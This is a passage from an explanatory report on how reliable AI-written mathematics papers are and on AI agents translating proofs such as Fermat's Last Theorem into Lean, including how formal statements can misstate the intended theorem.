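Errors in such a release can also spread between papers, as when a single wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three. Another paper in the release answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, its 62-page proof relies on two other new papers from the same release. If each of these three papers independently had a 2 percent chance of a fatal error, the risk for the final theorem would be 1 − 0.98³, or nearly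 6 percent. The risk would be higher for longer chains, unless someone checked the earlier papers first.

#### How many of the papers had formal proofs

Reports of how much of the release OpenAI formalized range from a third to 45 percent, because they count different things:

- Xena gives about 45 percent, which is the share of the 722 papers that came with any Lean code at all.
- Leech and colleagues give 42 percent, which is the share of results with a complete formal proof.
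- Quanta Magazine gives about a third, for results accompanied by formal proofs, without saying how it counted.

Xena also counts 290 theorems with Lean code and notes that for around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. If the remaining theorems, about 252, each belong to a different paper, they make up 35 percent of the 722 papers, which is close to the third that Quanta reports. The counts may also differ because OpenAI promised to keep adding formal proofs after the release.

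None of the three withdrawn papers had any Lean code, but this is weak evidence that formalization protected the other papers. About 55 percent of the papers had no code, so a single error in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not be in one without code. The kernel's check is a better reason to trust a formalized theorem, but it does not cover the written argument. Some of the revised papers had a formal proof of their main theorem.

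### First Proof

OpenAI chose which results to publish, whereas in First Proof, a test set up in early 2026, 11 mathematicians chose the problems. For the first round they took ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger theorem) from their own unreleased papers, so the AI systems could not have found the proofs online. Anyone could take part, and the deadline was one week.

Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that five of the OpenAI model's ten proofs appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to get six right, though experts disagreed about one. Together, the AI systems solved as many as eight of the ten problems, at least partially. The best public models at the time had solved only two in the team's own tests.

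The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models would cite a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation. Referees who look mainly at the difficult steps could easily miss such errors.

The organizers had already proved the lemmas, so a failed attempt was typically a wrong proof of a true statement. No counterexample to the statement could expose the error, so somebody had to read the proof. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said the first round taught them how difficult it can be to check the results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) likewise warned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The "five" and "six" above are not official scores, because the first round had no formal grading.

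For the second round, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade four AI systems' answers to ten new problems. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that seven problems received at least one correct solution. A few solutions were flawless, others needed minor revisions, and some failed.

The four systems together solved seven of the ten problems, but the typical answer may have been much worse than that suggests. If every system answered every problem, the graders had 40 solutions to read. The number of correct solutions could then range from 7 (18 percent), if only one system solved each of the seven problems, to 28 (70 percent), if all four systems did. This percentage matters more than the combined result to a mathematician who uses a single system and can't tell which answers are right.

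First Proof tested models from the first half of 2026, and the model behind OpenAI's October papers is newer. A failure rate of about half in February is therefore a poor guide to how often AI systems fail now.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table brings together what each source measured.

| Source | What it covers | How errors came to light | Result | Grades of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
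| Rivin | 48,996 arXiv papers in five fields | AI system, with no reported count of human confirmations | 10% flagged | Gaps, wrong proofs and false statements together |
| Quanta Magazine, on Axiom | Published papers behind the classification of finite simple groups | Formalization | 96 errors in 47 papers | Repairable gap or milder |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 refereed machine-learning papers | AI checker; people confirmed 263 of 316 flagged mistakes | 4.7 flagged per paper | Mostly minor |
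| Retraction Watch | 722 AI-written papers | OpenAI's announcement a day after release | 3 withdrawn | Fatal error, truth of the theorems unknown |
| Howlett | An OpenAI model's answers to ten First Proof problems | Informal reading by experts | About 5 correct | Mostly wrong proofs of true lemmas |
| Johnson | Four AI systems' answers to ten new First Proof problems | Grading by 30 mathematicians | 7 problems with a correct answer | From minor revisions to complete failure |

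Neither OpenAI's 0.4 percent nor the result of the first round of First Proof can be meaningfully compared with Rivin's 10 percent. The first comparison would make the model seem 24 times as reliable as human mathematicians. The second would make people seem five times as reliable as AI, because about half of the OpenAI model's answers failed in that round.

Part of the problem is that the papers were selected differently. The First Proof figures include the failures, while OpenAI released results on only 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. If it had published an attempt at every problem, the share of wrong papers would almost certainly have been much higher. Human authors also discard most of their failed attempts, so the arXiv papers that Rivin's system read are selected too, but by different standards.

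The methods of detection also differ, and would give very different error rates if applied to the same papers. An AI reader can raise false alarms, and Rivin's sometimes made mathematical mistakes of its own. Formalization catches nearly every error in the arguments it follows, including slips that no reader would care about. Counting withdrawals catches only errors that somebody found and nobody could quickly fix.

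Error counts don't measure severity. Axiom's 96 errors did not threaten the classification, but OpenAI lost three papers because of a single wrong sign.

A fair comparison would take random samples of refereed papers, unrefereed preprints and AI-written papers from the same field and try to formalize all of them. People would then grade each mistake and count the failed attempts at formalization as well as the successful ones. This was infeasible when a formal proof took years of work. Its feasibility now depends mostly on how quickly and cheaply AI can turn a written proof into code.

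## How fast can AI turn a proof into code that a computer can check?

By late 2026, AI could turn even a very long proof into code within days. In August, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that in November a team of 1,000 Claude agents formalized the theorem again in 28.7 hours, building on part of the earlier work. An agent here is a copy of the model that can edit files and run programs by itself. By comparison, authors commonly wait half a year or more for a referee's report.

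### From paper to code

Autoformalization starts by splitting the written proof into lemmas small enough to prove one at a time. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a problem from computer science. Prove2Me is a platform where many AI agents can work on the same formal proof.

Huang's main theorem is that if you choose more than half of the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner has √*n* or more chosen neighbors. On a square, where *n* is 2, any three corners include one that is next to both of the others.

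The proof uses a matrix, a square grid of numbers with a row and a column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if the two corners are neighbors, and 0 otherwise. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number λ such that multiplying some nonzero vector by the matrix only scales the vector by λ. The argument then splits like this:

- Half of the eigenvalues of the full matrix are √*n* and the other half are −√*n*.
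- By an older theorem of Cauchy's, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √*n* if one keeps only the rows and columns of the chosen corners.
- The largest eigenvalue of this smaller matrix is at most the largest number of chosen neighbors that any chosen corner has.

The number of neighbors is therefore at least √*n*. The Lean version also uses a fourth lemma to establish that the nonzero entries are in the right places, which a human reader would take for granted.

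Next, an agent writes each lemma as a formal statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. Different agents can then work on different lemmas, and the main proof does not have to wait for any of them. The theorem about even numbers shows how this works. The code below proves that the sum of three even numbers is even, using the theorem about two even numbers before anyone has proved it:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
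    IsEven (a + b) := sorry

theorem even_add_three (a b c : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b)
    (hc : IsEven c) : IsEven (a + b + c) :=
  even_add_even (a + b) c (even_add_even a b ha hb) hc
```

Once an agent replaces `sorry` with a proof, both theorems are complete. Chen and colleagues call a proof that relies on open lemmas a proof-sketch. An agent that can't prove a lemma directly can write a proof-sketch that splits it into smaller lemmas for other agents to try.

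Each agent sends its attempts to Lean, which accepts them or returns an error message that the agent uses to revise its code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a file that Lean rejected because of an "Ambiguous term". The agent worked out that Mathlib contains both a function and a group called Gamma, and that it had to specify which one it meant. If a lemma is false, no revision will help. On Prove2Me, an agent can submit a proof that it is false so that the other agents stop trying to prove it.

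People check only the main theorem, the definitions it depends on, and a few milestone lemmas. To make this easier, a separate agent that has not seen the paper translates the code back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the result with the paper. Agents can add other lemmas freely, because a badly worded lemma can't be proved unless it is true, in which case it either helps with the main proof or goes unused.

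Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof. Other proofs depend only on the statement, so a new proof doesn't force Lean to recheck them. It would be simpler to put the whole proof in a shared set of files and let the agents fill in every `sorry`, but agents that edit the same files interfere with each other, and Lean has to recheck everything that depends on a file whenever it changes.

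### From the prime number theorem to Fermat

People took 20 work-years to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture by hand. The table shows some of what AI has formalized since September 2025. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Date | Mathematics | What people supplied | Time | Lines of code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Prime number theorem (Math, Inc.) | Guidance whenever the AI got stuck | — | — | Hales |
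| January 2026 | Large parts of a topology textbook (Josef Urban) | — | 2 weeks | 130,000 | Hales |
| March 2026 | Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (Math, Inc.) | The paper | — | 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | Hales |
| May 2026 | Large parts of 26 textbooks (Meta) | — | — | — | Hales |
| August 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | The one-line goal and occasional priorities | 11 days | 13 million | Anthropic |
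| November 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem again (Anthropic) | 60 statements, their definitions and 47 proved lemmas | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | Martin |
| November 2026 | Four large results (Axiom Math) | — | — | — | Quanta Magazine |

The line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics the AI formalized, since the second Fermat proof is one-seventh as long as the first. Sources also disagree about the length of the sphere-packing code. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* puts it at around 120,000 lines, well below both of Hales's figures.

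The need for human help has fallen more clearly. In September 2025, people still had to step in when Math, Inc.'s system, Gauss, got stuck on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Half a year later, the company gave Gauss only the paper on 24-dimensional sphere packing. Gauss had just finished the 8-dimensional case, which a group led by Sidharth Hariharan had been formalizing by hand for about two years. The group had set aside part of that work for a student's undergraduate thesis. Hariharan told Scientific American that they were "to say the least, very surprised".

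Meta's project went less well. Quanta Magazine describes its translations of 26 textbooks as "riddled with errors". Lean can accept every proof in such a project even if some statements differ from those in the books. A textbook also has many theorems that matter in their own right, so its translators must get more statements right than a team formalizing a single theorem.

Axiom Math announced four formalizations in quick succession in November. They covered the classification of finite simple groups, the Weil conjectures, the first seven chapters of a textbook on cluster algebras, and the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. Outside experts, including Mathlib Initiative director Johan Commelin, told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with the work.

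### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on decades of earlier research, little of which had been translated into Lean.

The proof assumes that there is a solution *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ for some prime *p* and builds the curve *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ) from it. Wiles and Richard Taylor showed that curves of this kind correspond to modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that a much simpler modular form must also exist. No such form exists, so there is no solution. Ribet's theorem requires the curve to meet a technical condition, which follows from work by Barry Mazur.

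Claude followed a 1995 exposition of this argument. According to Buzzard's Xena post *FLT* (2026), the part about curves works only for primes from 17 up. Other mathematicians had already proved the cases for smaller primes in Lean.

The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind Prove2Me, adds that they duplicated work. The project succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, whose graph of statements shows which are still open and what depends on them. The 11 days appear to leave out the failed attempts, which supplied about 7 percent of the final code, not counting boilerplate.

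The successful run began in the early hours of August 7 with dozens of agents. A person wrote the one-line statement of the theorem. After that, people occasionally encouraged the agents or told them which tasks to do first, but wrote no mathematics. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth.

Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true. Anthropic reports that on the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before anyone had spent time on a proof. The second reviewer found it by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

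The formal proofs of Ribet's theorem and the main step of Wiles's argument remained incomplete until the end. At 10 p.m. on August 17, an agent proved the last missing lemma. Within seconds, every proof that depended on it was complete, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems.

At that point, Prove2Me had checked each proof only against the statements it relied on. The team recompiled every piece the next morning and built the whole proof as a single Lean project the day after that. The build confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`.

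Buzzard compiled the code himself and confirmed that it proves the theorem. He writes in Xena that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new from the result, because he was already 99.9 percent sure the proof was right and most number theorists were completely sure. But he was impressed that AI could formalize thousands of pages of research in 11 days.

#### The same theorem in 28.7 hours

For the November run, Anthropic used a newer model and replaced Prove2Me with general-purpose tools. One agent led the other 999, and they shared a database in which they claimed tasks and left notes. No researcher steered them. Martin reports that the run used a third as many output tokens as the first, which had used about six billion. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

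The run took about one-ninth of the time, partly because of the head start. The agents received the final theorem, 59 intermediate theorems to prove on the way, and the definitions these use. Choosing intermediate theorems and defining their terms correctly is a large part of formalizing a proof. The agents also received 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. The 11 days are therefore a better guide to how long a comparable proof would take from scratch, although a newer model would probably be faster.

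### Writing the code, checking it and reading the statement

The 11 days cover only writing the code. Lean took another 5 hours and 52 minutes to check it on a machine with 96 cores and 512 gibibytes of memory, according to an assessment that Claude wrote and Anthropic published. Writing the proof took about 45 times as long as checking it. Buzzard, who needed a similar machine, found that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files in the proof and 8,312 in Mathlib.

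Somebody also has to read the formal statement and decide whether it correctly expresses the theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem this takes a few minutes, since the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Other theorems can take far longer. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. If an expert could check 100 lines an hour, a made-up rate, the whole set would take 56 hours, compared with the eight to ten hours a referee spends on an average paper.

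A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which would take over 100 hours to read at the same speed. Faster AI provers would not reduce that reading time.

Even for Fermat's Last Theorem, people took longer than machines. Anthropic announced the proof on September 4, 18 days after the agents had finished it. When the company emailed Buzzard, he thought the sender was a crank and learned what the message was about only a week later.

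### Forecasts and what happened

In September 2025 Kontorovich doubted that formalization would ever catch up with research. In *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) he wrote that he could not even state most theorems he cared about in Lean. He assumed that new mathematics grows exponentially at a rate δ and formal libraries at a rate ε. If they start at sizes *M* and *F*, the formalized share of mathematics after time *t* is

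(*F*/*M*) × e^(−(δ − ε)*t*).

As long as δ is larger than ε, this share shrinks toward zero even though the library keeps growing. With invented rates of 5 and 3 percent a year, for example, the share would halve about every 35 years. Kontorovich allowed for one way to avoid this, which was to speed up formalization through automation.

That happened within a year, when Claude wrote in 11 days more than five times as much code as Mathlib contains. But AI also writes new mathematics faster, so it raises δ as well as ε. If we count only libraries that human experts have reviewed, ε may still be smaller than δ, because the reviewers have not sped up in the same way.

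Kontorovich also said he would enthusiastically use an AI that wrote only ten papers a year, if each came with a formal proof whose statement he could read and confirm. OpenAI's October release had roughly 250 papers with a formal proof of their main theorem.

In a passage that Hales quotes, Urban predicted in January 2026 that autoformalization might become "quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026". It has largely become easy for companies with enough computing power, but "ubiquitous" was too optimistic, since fewer than half of the papers in OpenAI's own release came with any Lean code.

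Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem shows how long specialists expected the work to take. It has £1 million in funding and runs from October 2024 to September 2029. He promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s in that time. Buzzard (2025), in *Formalizing Fermat*, said he was eight months into a five-year project. On April 8, 2026, Buzzard (2026), in the slides for *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, promised to discuss how autoformalization "might help further along the line". Claude finished the full proof four months later.

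The project is still unfinished, because Buzzard also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide to the modern proof for human readers. Claude's proof does neither, and it follows an older approach.

The agents' own estimates were also too long. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. Another step that an agent had estimated would take "weeks" took 2 hours and 16 minutes. Perhaps the model had learned how long such work takes from people who did it by hand.

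After seeing the Fermat proof, Buzzard predicted that mathematicians would start to see new research formalized "on the fly". Four days later, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a formal proof in Lean.

The most ambitious plan is the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Jared Lichtman of Stanford announced on September 8. It aims to turn all known mathematics into code, and Lichtman asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. A trillion lines is about 77,000 times the length of the first Fermat proof. At the speed of the Fermat build, 50 of the 96-core machines could check that much code in about a year, so checking would not be the main obstacle.

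### Where formalization is still slow

Large projects remain expensive. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more in its 11 days than his £1 million. Chen and colleagues report that earlier projects that formalized whole textbooks used tens of thousands of agents and had five-figure budgets. Running many agents also takes a lot of hardware. Martin reports that when about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran short of memory, disk space or processing power.

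Smaller projects are cheaper. Anthropic staff formalized Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days with three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem, which Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937, is weaker than the ternary Goldbach conjecture but still a serious result.

Maintaining the code may be harder than writing it. Lean and Mathlib change all the time, and updates can break old proofs. According to Claude's assessment, published by Anthropic, one upgrade of Lean and Mathlib changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. The code is also very repetitive because the agents worked on each theorem in isolation. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The shorter November proof may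 be easier to maintain, but it is still three-quarters the length of Mathlib.

Moving such code into Mathlib would make it easier to reuse, but Mathlib's reviewers already have a backlog of more than 2,600 proposed changes. Contributors to Mathlib must also understand everything an AI has written for them. And much of the Fermat code is too narrow for a general library. For example, the agents proved Ribet's theorem only in the special case they needed, so anyone who needs the full theorem will have to prove the rest.

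Fields that Mathlib barely covers also remain a problem. After the sphere-packing project, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that his company could not yet formalize proofs in many areas because the building blocks were missing. The Fermat agents got around this by writing their own definitions of dozens of advanced objects. A mistake in one of these could not have changed the meaning of the final theorem, because its statement uses only definitions from Mathlib. But even stating the Hodge conjecture requires thousands of lines of new definitions, and a mistake in those could change the meaning of the statement.

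## Does the computer code state the intended theorem?

According to Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a formal statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. After OpenAI released its 722 papers, Buzzard set out four questions in Xena that people should answer before they trust AI-written Lean code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
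2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code really prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Programs can do most of the checking for questions 2 to 4, although code that once compiled may stop compiling. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the owners of a small website report that they asked Buzzard's questions about 26 of their own Lean files and found that two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Question 1 usually needs a reader who understands both the code and the mathematics. Buzzard has no reason to think that OpenAI's code will fail any of these tests, but as of mid-November nobody had applied them systematically.

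### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks right and isn't. Slightly rearranged, it is the first definition below:

```lean
def FermatWrong : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

def FermatRight : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 →
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol `ℕ` is another way to write `Nat`, and each arrow means "if … then". `FermatWrong` states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* if *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 with *n* = 3 is a counterexample. `FermatRight` excludes it by requiring all three numbers to be positive.

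Lean accepts both definitions because each is grammatical. It would reject any attempted proof of `FermatWrong`, since the statement is false. An AI system that tried to prove it would get stuck or find the counterexample, and either outcome might lead someone to notice the mistake. A faulty statement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it.

### Four ways to get a statement wrong

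The table shows the main types of misformalization, using the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even.

| Mistake | Faulty version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing assumption | If *a* is even, then *a* + *b* is even | False, because 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Wrong definition | The right sentence, but "even" means three times a whole number | True, but about multiples of three |
| Trivial statement | If *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even | True, but it assumes its own conclusion |
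| Weaker theorem | If *a* and *b* are even and equal, then *a* + *b* is even | True, but it covers only sums like 4 + 4 |

Lean would accept a proof of every version except the one with the missing assumption.

Formal statements often lack assumptions that an author stated away from the theorem itself. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used AI agents to translate a logic textbook into Lean. The textbook sometimes introduces an assumption for a whole section, and agents that read only the text near a theorem missed it. They then wrote theorems that nobody could prove, which was discovered only when other agents tried.

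Errors in definitions can be hard to spot. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a large collection of Lean statements, mostly of open and solved research problems, that Google DeepMind maintains. One contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3*x*² + *x* + 5, and required every coefficient to be odd. In Lean, however, a polynomial also has a coefficient for each higher power of *x*, and these are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been trivially true. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the polynomial's degree to be odd.

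A statement can also be trivial because its author put the conclusion into the assumptions. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) lists 20 entries that prove less than the textbook theorems they are named after. In 11 of them, the textbook's conclusion is part of the definition of the object, so the theorem only repeats part of that definition. The library labels these entries openly, but someone who saw only the theorem's name and the fact that Lean accepted the proof could easily be misled.

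A similar trick is possible when a question leaves a blank for the answer. Reservoir, Lean's online package index, gives the example of a task that asks for a statement A and a proof that A is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. A solver can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as A, and Lean accepts the resulting one-step proof.

When the code proves a weaker theorem than the paper states, it has often added an assumption or covered only some cases. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes a textbook theorem about square matrices of any size that the Lean code proves only for sizes 1 to 7, as seven separate theorems. Intermediate results can be weaker too. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found a lemma in OpenAI's code that needs control of five extra derivatives, while the corresponding paper needs only four.

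An extra assumption in the formal statement is sometimes harmless. When a mathematician used the AI system Aristotle to solve one of Paul Erdős's problems, the formal statement contained an unintended assumption. Aristotle's proof never used that assumption, so it also proved the intended theorem.

#### What a program can find without the paper

Some faulty statements can be detected from the code alone, for instance because their assumptions contradict each other. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested how many a program can catch this way. The program flagged 47 statements, 45 of them correctly. It also had a looser test that counted assumptions the theorem did not need. But the tests caught only 5 to 8 percent of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others were "true, consistent and about the wrong thing", which nobody can recognize without reading the original text.

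Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is an experimental collection of research papers that AI has formalized. The kernel has accepted the code, but the collection comes with a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements match those in the papers.

### Fifty theorems from the Annals of Mathematics

Experts who write formal statements by hand also make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers that the journal had published since 2020. Buzzard led the ten-month project, which did not cover the proofs.

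The team reviewed each statement for missing assumptions, special cases that fail and misreadings of the paper. It then had Claude Fable 5 audit every file, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and then Claude again. These AI audits found no significant problem in 32 cases and mistakes in the formalization in 11. In the remaining 7, they found that the paper's own theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption.

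22 percent of the statements still had a mistake after specialists had written and reviewed them. The team fixed these before releasing the dataset, and nobody had found another by early October. The paper doesn't describe the 11 mistakes individually, so it is unclear how many would have let a prover succeed by proving an easier theorem than the intended one.

The assumptions missing from the published papers were mostly trivial. One theorem bounds a positive number above by a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ is 1 because the logarithm is 0. Another is false for *n* = 2 and needs *n* to be at least 3. A third omits the condition that a set must not be empty. Specialists would supply such assumptions without thinking, which is probably why referees let the omissions through.

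Browning and colleagues translated such theorems as the authors presumably meant them, rather than literally, and asked the authors when the meaning was unclear. Some terms have several accepted meanings. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation may have to be smooth, or may only have to satisfy the equation in a weaker sense. A paper's main theorem and definitions do not always make clear which meaning the author intended.

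This is harder with an AI-written paper, since the person who posted it may not know what an ambiguous sentence was supposed to mean. A reader could ask the model, but it might give a new interpretation instead of the original one.

The dataset also favors theorems that are easy to state. Of the 50 statements, 36 are from the easiest of five grades, in which Mathlib already contains every definition the theorem needs, and none are from the two hardest. Statements that need many new definitions have more places for mistakes, so the error rate for research mathematics as a whole could well be higher than 22 percent if people wrote the statements in the same way.

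By October 2, about six and a half weeks after the team posted its statements on a public leaderboard, entrants using AI provers had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of them. These proofs show that the 40 statements are true, so no missing assumption has made them false, but any of them could still be weaker than the corresponding theorem in the paper.

#### Hundreds of corrections to formal conjectures

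Google DeepMind's collection has needed many more corrections. Browning and colleagues report that it held 3,604 formal statements by October 2. By then, they report, its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations, or about one for every seven statements. One statement can need several fixes, so this does not mean that a seventh of the statements were wrong.

*Formal Conjectures* gives different totals, with 291 fixed misformalizations among 7,559 statements. This larger number of statements includes more than 2,700 that only test definitions or support other statements. Of the 291 misformalizations, 87 percent arose in the translation into Lean. The most common cause was misreading or leaving out part of the source, such as an assumption. The next most common was misunderstanding how Lean represents things, as with zero in Buzzard's Fermat example. Only 5 percent came from errors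 in the source.

A closer audit of 100 statements from the collection suggests that most of these mistakes would not lead to false credit. The auditors found 14 unfaithful statements, which they treat as a minimum. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the intended problem but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and only three were weaker than intended. The sample includes textbook exercises and simple tests as well as research problems.

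A statement of an open problem is also more likely to contain an unnoticed mistake than one with a proof. Many errors make a statement false, and a proof rules those out. Google DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the collection to find such mistakes. When AlphaProof proves or disproves something, it is usually because the statement was faulty.

### When the statement needs thousands of lines of definitions

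How hard it is for a reader to check that the code states the intended theorem depends mostly on how much of the theorem's vocabulary is already in Mathlib. Browning and colleagues sorted all 207 papers that the *Annals* published from 2020 to mid-2026 by how hard their main theorems would be to state. They could state the main theorems of 40 papers directly with Mathlib's definitions. For 30 others, they judged that writing the missing definitions would be a major research project. Theorems in fields such as symplectic geometry are often essentially impossible to state in Lean at present.

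The table compares three well-known examples.

| Theorem | Length of the formal proof | What a reader must check beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | A one-line statement |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | None, as it is still open | Over 10,000 lines |

The length of the first two proofs makes no difference to the last column.

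The classification has a much longer statement than Fermat's Last Theorem because it is a list. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the entries: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, 16 infinite families built from finite number systems, and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The code must define every entry, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups.

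Axiom's statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 files, and the 5,600 lines of definitions are scattered among them. A reader must first work out which lines affect the theorem's meaning.

Buzzard writes that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of the Monster accidentally described another group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that the list contains every finite simple group would then be false, so it could not be proved.

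A proof is much weaker evidence that no entry is too broad. If a faulty definition let in extra groups, the list would still contain every finite simple group, so the claim would be weaker but still true. An entry that included all finite groups would make the claim trivial.

#### Testing a definition

One way to catch bad definitions is to prove simple facts about them. The definition of even numbers from earlier passes these two tests:

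```lean
example : IsEven 4 := ⟨2, rfl⟩
example : ¬ IsEven 3 := fun ⟨k, hk⟩ => by omega
```

The first line proves that 4 is even because it is twice 2, and the second proves that 3 is not even. If the author had typed 3 instead of 2 in the definition, both proofs would fail. *Formal Conjectures* counts 2,144 such tests in Google DeepMind's collection.

The same idea works for the finite simple groups, whose sizes mathematicians have known for decades. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), Höhn builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proves each group's size and simplicity. Size alone cannot identify every group, because two of the families contain different groups of the same size. Höhn tells these apart by counting the classes of elements that cancel out when applied twice.

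If somebody proved that Axiom's definitions describe the same groups as Höhn's, any mistake would have to be in both, which is less likely because different people wrote them. The proof would still not cover 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster.

The Hodge conjecture has no proof yet, so nobody can use one to test the proposed statement. The 10,000 lines of code define, among other things, the cycle class map, which connects shapes given by polynomial equations with the algebraic objects the conjecture is about.

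### Code that leaves out the main theorem

For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code is correct but does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers, which Buzzard discusses in Xena, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls already impressive but which is not the whole conjecture. He stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code proved more than this, and his impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete. A reader who sees that a paper has Lean code could still wrongly assume that the code proves the result in the title.

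OpenAI's December 2026 release on four-dimensional spheres is a milder case. The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere can also be smoothly matched to the standard sphere. A single exception, called an exotic sphere, would disprove it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the Lean code proves that one exists, while OpenAI's six papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many. Anyone relying on the broader claims has to trust the written proofs.

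Authors can easily overstate what their code proves without meaning to. Six kernels had accepted all 26 of Artificial Wasteland's Lean files, but when its owners compared the files with the pages that described them, they found 13 statements on the pages that went beyond what the code proved.

### Is a short statement easier to check than a long proof?

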